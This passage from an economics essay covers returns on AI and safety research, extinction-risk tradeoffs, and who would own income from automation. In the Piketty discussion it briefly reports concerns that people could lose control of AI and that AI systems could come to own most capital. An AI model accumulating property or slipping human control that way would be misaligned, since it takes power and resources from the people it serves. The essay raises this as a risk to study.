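The conservative estimate is a return of about $5 per dollar spent on research, rising to $10 or even $20 after allowing for better health or for growth that official statistics miss. If half of productivity growth came from experience on the job and other free sources, each figure would halve. Even the lowest would be $2, so past research was almost certainly a very good investment for society.

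### Why the next dollar may earn less

Whether to spend more on AI depends on the return on the next dollar, which could differ substantially from the average return on past dollars. One reason is that ideas get harder to find. Extra research today brings discoveries forward, but later researchers then face harder problems, so part of the lead disappears. With a b of 3 and growth of 1.8% a year, the lead shrinks by about 5.4% a year (3 × 1.8%). Adding that to the 5% discount rate cuts the return from $13.30 to $6.40. If competing teams duplicate half of one another's extra work, the return falls to $3.20.

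Most AI spending buys equipment, but the formula applies to ideas. An idea can stay useful for centuries, while the social return on a chip is limited to what its owners and users gain during its short life. Jones and Summers point out that when new ideas work only inside new machines, research and equipment earn the high return together. Some spending on chips may therefore deserve part of the credit for better algorithms, since researchers need chips to develop them.

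Human-level AI would raise the return on research, although the gain would shrink as ideas got harder to find. Benjamin Jones shows that a small improvement in research machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of research costs. If that share is one-third, machines that are 10% better speed up research by about 3%, and further improvements add less and less. AI that takes over researchers' own tasks has a much larger effect, as his figures for faster research showed.

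Jones and Summers give two reasons to think the next dollar invested might return nearly as much to society as the average dollar. First, investors choose projects by their private return, but most of the social return is spillover, the benefits that reach other people. If spillovers have little to do with private returns, a project that barely attracts investors can be just as useful to others as a very profitable one. Second, research is hard to predict. At one leading venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups barely predicted which would succeed. If investors can't pick the best projects first, some of those projects will still be available for the next dollar to fund.

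This argument is persuasive for small laboratories working on different problems, but weaker for a handful of companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars training similar models, because much of the extra spending duplicates a rival's. The historical average also makes no allowance for a technology that might destroy the economy, because no past invention has done so.

### Too little investment or too much

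Spillovers normally lead companies to invest too little in research, because the companies pay the whole cost and receive only part of the benefit. By default, the planner in *GATE* counts every benefit, and Epoch AI warns that this could make the model's forecasts much too fast. An optional setting, the "R&D wedge", corrects for this. With a wedge of 5, investors behave as if each dollar of research on chips and algorithms did only a fifth as much as it does.

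Suppose a $1 billion research project is worth $4 billion to society. Investors with a wedge of 5 value it at a fifth of that, $0.8 billion, and turn it down. When investors throughout the simulation do this, chips and software improve more slowly and automation arrives later. The simulation simplifies by assuming that investors never discover their mistake, but real investors who knew the true benefit would still have no way to collect it.

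The wedge covers only benefits to other people. Companies also ignore the harm they do to others, which leads them to invest too much. In the San Francisco talk, Charles Jones compared the race between AI laboratories to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. The heads of the laboratories may worry about safety and might all prefer to slow down together, but each reasons that stopping would achieve little while five others carry on, and that whoever succeeds will be famous.

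A company can therefore spend too little on research that others could reuse and too much on overtaking its rivals. A subsidy for all AI investment would encourage both kinds of spending.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

Most harms from AI so far have been small compared with its benefits. The largest possible harms are that advanced AI helps someone kill very large numbers of people, for example with an engineered virus, or that people lose control of it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

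American government agencies value safety measures at about $10 million per "statistical life" saved. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 1,000 people each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, they pay $10 million together and can expect to prevent one death. By this measure, a 0.1-percentage-point rise in everyone's chance of death costs $10,000 a person, or $3.4 trillion for the 340 million people in the United States.

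A term this large can change the sign of the social return. Suppose the country invests $1 trillion in AI and gets benefits of $5 for each dollar, the conservative figure for research in general, for a net gain of $4 trillion. If the investment also raises the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points, the gain shrinks to $0.6 trillion, and at 0.12 points it disappears. Even with benefits of $13.30 for each dollar, a rise of 0.36 points would cancel the gain. Nobody can measure a risk this precisely, so the sign of the return on the largest AI investments is uncertain even if their economic benefits are known.

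Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Suppose that running an advanced AI for a year raises consumption permanently by 10%, with a 1% chance that everyone dies. A 1% chance of losing all future years is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so running the AI is worthwhile. With a 2% chance, the loss is equivalent to 12% of consumption, and people should switch the AI off. The break-even risk is about 1.7%.

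The same rule applies to smaller gains. Wachter and Wachter estimate that current AI spending implies a lasting 5% rise in output, which would justify an extra risk of up to 0.8 percentage points. The 0.66% gain that Acemoglu forecasts would justify about 0.1 points.

For larger gains, the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. This is measured by θ, which also appeared in the formula for interest rates. If θ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being. If θ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. With a 1% yearly risk and a θ of 1, Jones finds that people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for 55 times as much consumption. With a θ of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction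 for 57% more consumption.

In a second version of the model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

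Jones thinks a θ of 2 or 3 is closer to what people want, since he would not take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. In his San Francisco talk, he gave even lower limits on the acceptable risk, 2% and 0.5%, for 10% growth alone. Extra consumption, such as a fourth television, is not worth dying for. Halving death rates matters far more than even unlimited consumption, because people then weigh lives against lives and might accept a considerable risk for another hundred years of life.

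The medical column is the weakest part of the argument because it assumes that the only alternative to having AI now is never having it. Ordinary medical research will keep cutting death rates without AI, and people who wait might get the same cures from a safer system. Jones acknowledges that delay could be better while the risk is still falling. His model also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people would consider extinction much worse.

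Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. The acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings no medical gains, because an enormous future is at stake. But if AI does bring medical gains, every later generation lives longer too, and it rises above 90% in one of Jones's examples. The method therefore cannot settle whether to build such AI, but it does identify the quantities the decision depends on.

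### What one day sooner is worth

The next dollar spent on AI probably affects when human-level AI arrives more than whether it does. If human-level AI adds $10 trillion a year to output, its arrival one day sooner is worth about $27 billion. Halving death rates would also save about 4,650 American lives a day, given the 1% yearly death rate that Jones assumes. At $10 million per life, that adds $47 billion, which is an upper limit because most people who die are old and the $10 million value is for a 40-year-old.

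If the chance of catastrophe is 1% whenever the AI arrives, getting it a day sooner only brings that risk forward by a day. The expected loss is 1% of one day of life for 340 million people, worth about $2.3 billion. But hurrying may leave less time to make the AI safe. If losing that day raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, the expected cost to Americans alone would be $34 billion, more than the extra output is worth. If the medical gains are included, the benefits would equal the costs at an increase of about 1 in 46,000.

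The social return on speeding up AI therefore depends mainly on how much each day of delay reduces the risk. If researchers would use the extra time well, investing in speed could easily have a negative return. Speeding up AI is very valuable if the risk does not depend on when it arrives.

### The return on safety research

Spending can also reduce the risk directly. Jones starts from a 1% risk of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of US GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending more than 5% of GDP a year, if the spending removed the whole risk.

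The full model assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's entire GDP would remove a quarter of it. If the danger arrives in ten years, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year until then. Across 10 million runs with varied assumptions, the average is 8.1%. In a third of the runs, the optimal spending is zero, typically because the risk is small or hard to reduce. The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

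These recommendations are not justified when the costs and benefits are converted into dollars. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to express the value of a life in years of consumption but the spending in ten-year blocks, which overstates the return on safety spending tenfold. With matching units, the main case would justify no spending at all.

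That result says more about the main case than about safety research. It assumes that a year's GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the risk, and the first few billion dollars should do much better than that average, because researchers can start with the most promising work. In the San Francisco talk, Charles Jones suggested spending $100 billion a year and guessed that AI companies and others were spending perhaps $1 billion. Over ten years his proposal would cost $1 trillion, and its return depends on how far it reduces the risk:

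| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Value to Americans | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $0.34 trillion | $0.34 |
| 0.03 points | $1.0 trillion | $1.0 |
| 0.15 points | $5.1 trillion | $5.1 |
| 0.4 points | $13.6 trillion | $13.6 |

If the risk is 1%, safety research breaks even by removing about a thirtieth of it, and matches the conservative return on ordinary research by removing about a seventh. If the risk is 5%, both shares are a fifth as large. If the risk is 0.1%, safety research would have to remove nearly a third of it to break even. These figures understate the benefit because they leave out people in other countries and everyone not yet born. Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism's Limited Role* likewise argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to future generations.

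Safety research also has the largest gap between private and social returns. A company that spends $1 billion on reducing extinction risk pays the full cost, while nearly all of the benefit goes to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. It has some selfish reasons to invest in safety, since customers avoid unreliable products and courts may hold it responsible for accidents. But these reasons don't apply to extinction, because no customers or courts would remain.

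Charles Jones proposes a very large tax on AI chips, perhaps ten times their price, with the revenue going to safety research. Other countries could verify a chip tax fairly easily, which matters if the United States and China are to slow down together. But the tax would be the same for chips that run a hospital's scheduling software as for chips used in a dangerous experiment, and it would delay any medical advances. By the one-day calculation, a year's delay would cost up to $27 trillion if it gave up $10 trillion of output and the medical gains. If only American lives are counted, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to be worth it.

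## Who would own the income from machines

The sum of everyone's gains and losses doesn't show who gets them. If machines could do every task and their number kept growing, nearly all income would go to their owners. Everyone else's standard of living would then depend on who owned capital, how much the owners saved and what governments taxed.

Suppose an economy has two households that earn the same wage, and one of them owns all the shares. The second row of the table uses the growth and labour share from Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030. The last two rows are invented.

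| Labour share | Combined income | Household with only wages | Household with wages and all shares | First household if it owned a tenth of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $200,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 | $68,000 |
| 45% | $265,000 | $60,000 | $205,000 | $74,000 |
| 20% | $400,000 | $40,000 | $360,000 | $72,000 |
| 5% | $2,000,000 | $50,000 | $1,950,000 | $240,000 |

In the last row, a tenth of the shares brings in almost four times as much as the wage. Most Americans own far less than that. In 2023 the richest 1% held 54% of the listed shares that households own and the poorest half held 1%, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Each trillion dollars of dividends on those shares would therefore pay an average of about $160,000 to each person in the top group and $59 to each person in the poorest half. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in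 housing. Trammell and Patel expect cheap houses to gain little from automation, because houses produce only housing.

### Whether inequality would grow without limit

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth becomes more concentrated over generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when owners build more machines than workers can use, each machine earns less and wages rise, so the inequality corrects itself. They argue that AI will stop this from happening.

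The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. The US figure, before taxes and benefits, is 0.42. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If nearly all income came from capital, and everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return, the coefficient might settle at about 0.95. If the richest saved a larger share or earned a higher return, it would keep rising towards 1.

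This argument assumes that machines stay profitable however many people build. Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital's share of income could well rise a long way, but that 100% is an extreme case. Investors stop adding machines when the next one would not earn enough to cover its loss of value plus the return they want. Rapid progress makes equipment obsolete, so a machine could lose 30% of its value a year. If investors also want a 3% return, a $50,000 machine has to earn $16,500 a year. An AI system that replaced one employee would easily earn that at first, but a shortage of land or energy could eventually stop further copies from doing so. Capital's share might then stop rising at 70% or 80%.

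This is a good objection to the claim that a few families would own almost everything. It is less reassuring about inequality in general, because in the table the household with only wages gets 10% of income when the capital share is 80%, down from 30%.

Differences in saving then widen the gap. If two families start with equal fortunes and earn 20% a year on them, but one spends half of its income and the other a tenth, the thriftier family is about 33 times as rich as the other after 50 years, even though the other's fortune has grown 117-fold.

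The rich may also earn higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. Private companies, which most people cannot invest in, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Trammell told Patel in a later interview that this was a modest obstacle for ordinary investors, because most large companies are still publicly listed and he expected the leading AI companies to list too.

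Large fortunes have often shrunk because heirs spent them or foundations gave them away. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that limit what heirs can spend, and AI may make such limits easier to enforce. Heirs who did lose the money could not earn it back by working. Alex Imas doubted in the interview that many people would want to accumulate wealth forever, since most eventually want to enjoy it or use it to win admiration. But wealth could still become concentrated if only a few people kept reinvesting, because their fortunes would outgrow everyone else's.

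In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but objects to several premises they leave unstated. These are that people stay in control of AI, own the capital themselves instead of losing it to AI systems, and keep their property rights however much they own. He argues that an AI system told to maximise returns would invest better than any person, so if the law let such systems own property, they would end up with most of it.

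Even if all these premises held, Zvi would not mind somebody owning a galaxy as long as everyone else was rich and safe. He takes more seriously the fear that the very rich would use their money to control governments.

The unstated premises make the argument a poor forecast for the distant future. They are more plausible for the first decades, when people would still run governments and could write the tax laws.

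### When young workers cannot afford to save

Trammell and Patel assume owners reinvest. *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, assumes owners spend everything before they die and reaches a different kind of bad outcome.

In the model Kotlikoff describes in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, people work when they are young, live on their savings when they are old and leave nothing to their children. Firms produce goods with software and physical equipment. Young people either write software or become priests, whose work software cannot do. Kotlikoff says one journal after another rejected the paper as too conjectural.

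When software lasts longer, firms want more of it. Programmers' pay rises, some priests become programmers, and the young save more, which pays for more equipment. But the old code keeps running, so new programmers compete with code written by people who have retired or died. Their pay falls, they save less, and the economy ends up with less equipment. If it loses enough equipment, output falls despite the better software, and later generations are worse off than if the software had never improved.

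That result depends heavily on where savings come from. In the earlier example economy with four machines per worker, machines do 40% of the tasks, output is 1.74 and the wage is 1.04. Suppose young people save half their wages, and these savings buy all the machines the next generation will use. An invention then lets machines do more of the tasks. The last column shows what happens if investors instead build machines until each one earns what it did before the invention.

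| Tasks machines do after the invention | Output at first | Output in the long run | Long-run wage | Long-run wage if investors follow profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.91 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| 70% | 2.64 | 1.38 | 0.41 | 7.71 |

In the second row, output jumps by half and then falls to 20% below its starting level, because workers receive a smaller share of income and cannot pay for enough machines. If investors follow profits instead, the same invention raises the wage more than sevenfold. The example leaves out the early boom in programmers' pay.

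In a related model, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, found that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when saving is low and when customers readily switch between automated goods and other goods. Small improvements in robots sometimes do lasting harm while large ones help. Transfers between generations can ensure that every generation gains.

In the United States, a growing stock of machines owned by few people seems more likely than a shortage of machines. The richest tenth of Americans hold 93% of household-owned listed shares, so investment does not depend mainly on young workers' wages. Kotlikoff says there is hardly any evidence that people in rich countries care much about the generations after them, but machines outlast their owners whether or not the owners meant to leave them to anyone. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting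 that about half of the money people leave behind is what they had not spent when they died.

### What sharing the income would take

Paying $12,000 a year to each of 340 million Americans would cost $4.1 trillion, or 13% of current output. Trammell pointed out to Patel that how a government raises money and how it hands it out are separate choices. The table compares ways to fund the payment, on top of existing taxes:

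| Source of the money | What the payment would take |
|---|---|
| Tax on capital income | About a third of all capital income now, or a sixth in the extreme scenario for 2030 |
| Tax on consumption | A rate of about 19%, if people spend two-thirds of output |
| Tax on land and other natural resources | More than exists: all of their income, about 5% of the total, would pay $4,600 a person |
| Publicly owned shares that pay 4% a year | $102 trillion of shares, nearly as much as all American capital |
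| Publicly owned compute | More than exists: all American spending on AI in the extreme scenario would pay at most $6,200 a person |

Owning compute would bring in much more if AI did all the work. If AI did that work for half of what employees earn now, about $13,800 per person would remain after running costs, but the government would first have to pay for replacing worn-out chips from that.

A tax on capital income can also fall on workers. Albrecht argues that savers who insist on a certain return will invest less until they get it, which lowers wages. In the bread town, each machine earns its owner four loaves an hour. If the government takes 20% of that income, a machine has to earn five loaves before tax for its owner to keep four. Owners therefore let the number of machines fall from 100 to 69, and the wage drops from 6 loaves to about 5.2. Giving workers all the tax revenue adds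 about 0.7 loaves, which leaves them slightly worse off than before the tax.

This objection is much weaker once machines can do every task. In the care home, a worker earns 0.8 units of care an hour whether the home has 200 units of compute or 2,000. With 2,000, a 20% tax on what compute earns would raise another 0.8 units an hour for each worker. Even if the tax drove away half of the compute, each worker would get 1.2 units an hour in total. Albrecht's case is therefore strongest for the transition, when workers still need machines to work with.

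After full automation, the tax would slow growth, because growth would then come from reinvested profits. If it cut growth from 10% to 8% a year, the economy would be 60% smaller after 50 years than without the tax. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth in order to limit inequality. They also suggest taxing large inheritances in particular, because people save mainly for themselves and so would reduce their saving less. Zvi objects that the very rich may no longer be dying by then, which would leave few large inheritances to tax.

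A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, avoids most of this damage. It takes the same share of a dollar whether people spend it now or later, so it gives them no reason to save less. But it doesn't change who owns the machines or who holds the power that comes with owning them. Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood also point out that people's consumption would become too small a tax base if AI systems used a growing share of output.

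### Compensating workers during the transition

Before machines can do everything, some of the largest gains may go to workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models three groups of workers. Pay falls for workers AI can replace, such as customer service staff. It rises in line with output for workers who benefit from AI without building it, such as nurses, and faster than output for those who help build it, such as software architects. Taxing the workers who help build AI and paying those it can replace can leave every worker better off than before AI.

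How the tax changes over time depends on the goal. To keep replaceable workers at their old standard of living, the tax rate has to rise at first, as their wages fall. It can fall later, because a small share of much higher pay is then enough. To give everyone an equal share of the gains, the rate has to keep rising.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said the solution will "involve taxes on people like me", and OpenAI has proposed higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income. But Jackson and Kanik find that if one company controls AI, a tax on its profits does not raise enough in the early years to cover displaced workers' losses, because those losses grow faster than the profits.

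The model assumes that people work the same hours however heavily the government taxes them, and that building AI requires people. But human-level AI could build more AI, so the pay of the people who build it would fall too, and the government would have to tax the owners of capital instead.

### Cash or shares

Imas worries that a universal income, a regular payment to everyone, would make people who could no longer earn money dependent on whoever was in power. A negative income tax has the same weakness, but it can protect people from the day it becomes law. It guarantees a minimum income and reduces the payment as people earn more. With a minimum of $12,000 and a reduction of 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 receives a payment of $7,000, and payments stop at earnings of $24,000.

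Giving everybody shares, sometimes called universal basic capital, would make people owners. A government could still confiscate the shares, but it would have to take property that people already held. Shares take years to pay much, so they would not help someone who lost a job six months after the scheme began.

Choosing which shares to buy is also difficult. If the government bought shares only in Anthropic, and a robotics company then took over Anthropic's markets, the public would own little of value. In the interview with Patel, Trammell preferred taxing broadly and using the revenue to buy shares for everyone over seizing the shares of a few famous companies. Buying shares in many companies is safer, although it would miss gains in those that stay private.

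### Capital flight and countries without AI companies

If one country taxes capital and others don't, it may lose capital to them. Investors rarely move a factory, but they choose where to build the next one. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor earns 5% a year and puts all new money in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in about a decade. If the return is 100%, this takes less than a year.

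Robot factories would not need a skilled local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space. Today, large countries can pressure tax havens because the havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on American payments if they hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. A haven full of robot factories might grow too large to threaten. Trammell and Patel therefore think a tax on capital would need nearly worldwide agreement. But such an agreement could not make people save, so Albrecht's objection would remain.

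Countries without AI companies have little capital to tax. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their cheap labour much more productive. If machines did not need labour, cheap labour would no longer be an advantage, and a country's income would depend on the capital it already owned. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own about half of those in South Africa.

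Imas and Trammell suggested to Patel that such countries buy shares across the world's AI industry, through a national fund or subsidies for their citizens. Suppose a country with an income of $1,000 a person invests $50 a person every year for 20 years:

| Yearly return | Fund per person after 20 years | Yearly income from it per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,650 | $83 |
| 20% | $9,300 | $1,870 |

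At the higher return, which rapid automation might bring, the fund would earn almost twice the country's original income.

Countries could also benefit without owning anything if AI turned out to be like electricity, whose users gained far more than the power companies. Imas thinks this is more likely if open-weight models stay only six to nine months behind the best. Poorer countries can sometimes skip a stage in adopting technology. Nigeria, for example, adopted mobile banking more widely than Germany did. Trammell would also pay for training people in case human-level AI takes a long time to arrive, though Patel doubted that countries with poor schools would do this well.

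The worst case for poor countries is AI just good enough to make goods in rich countries more cheaply than workers in poor countries can. Poor countries would lose export jobs, while growth would be too slow for their savings to earn much. Trammell thinks that only a narrow range of outcomes would do this much harm in rich countries, but that the range is wider for poor ones because they start with so little capital. He advises poor countries to start buying capital now.
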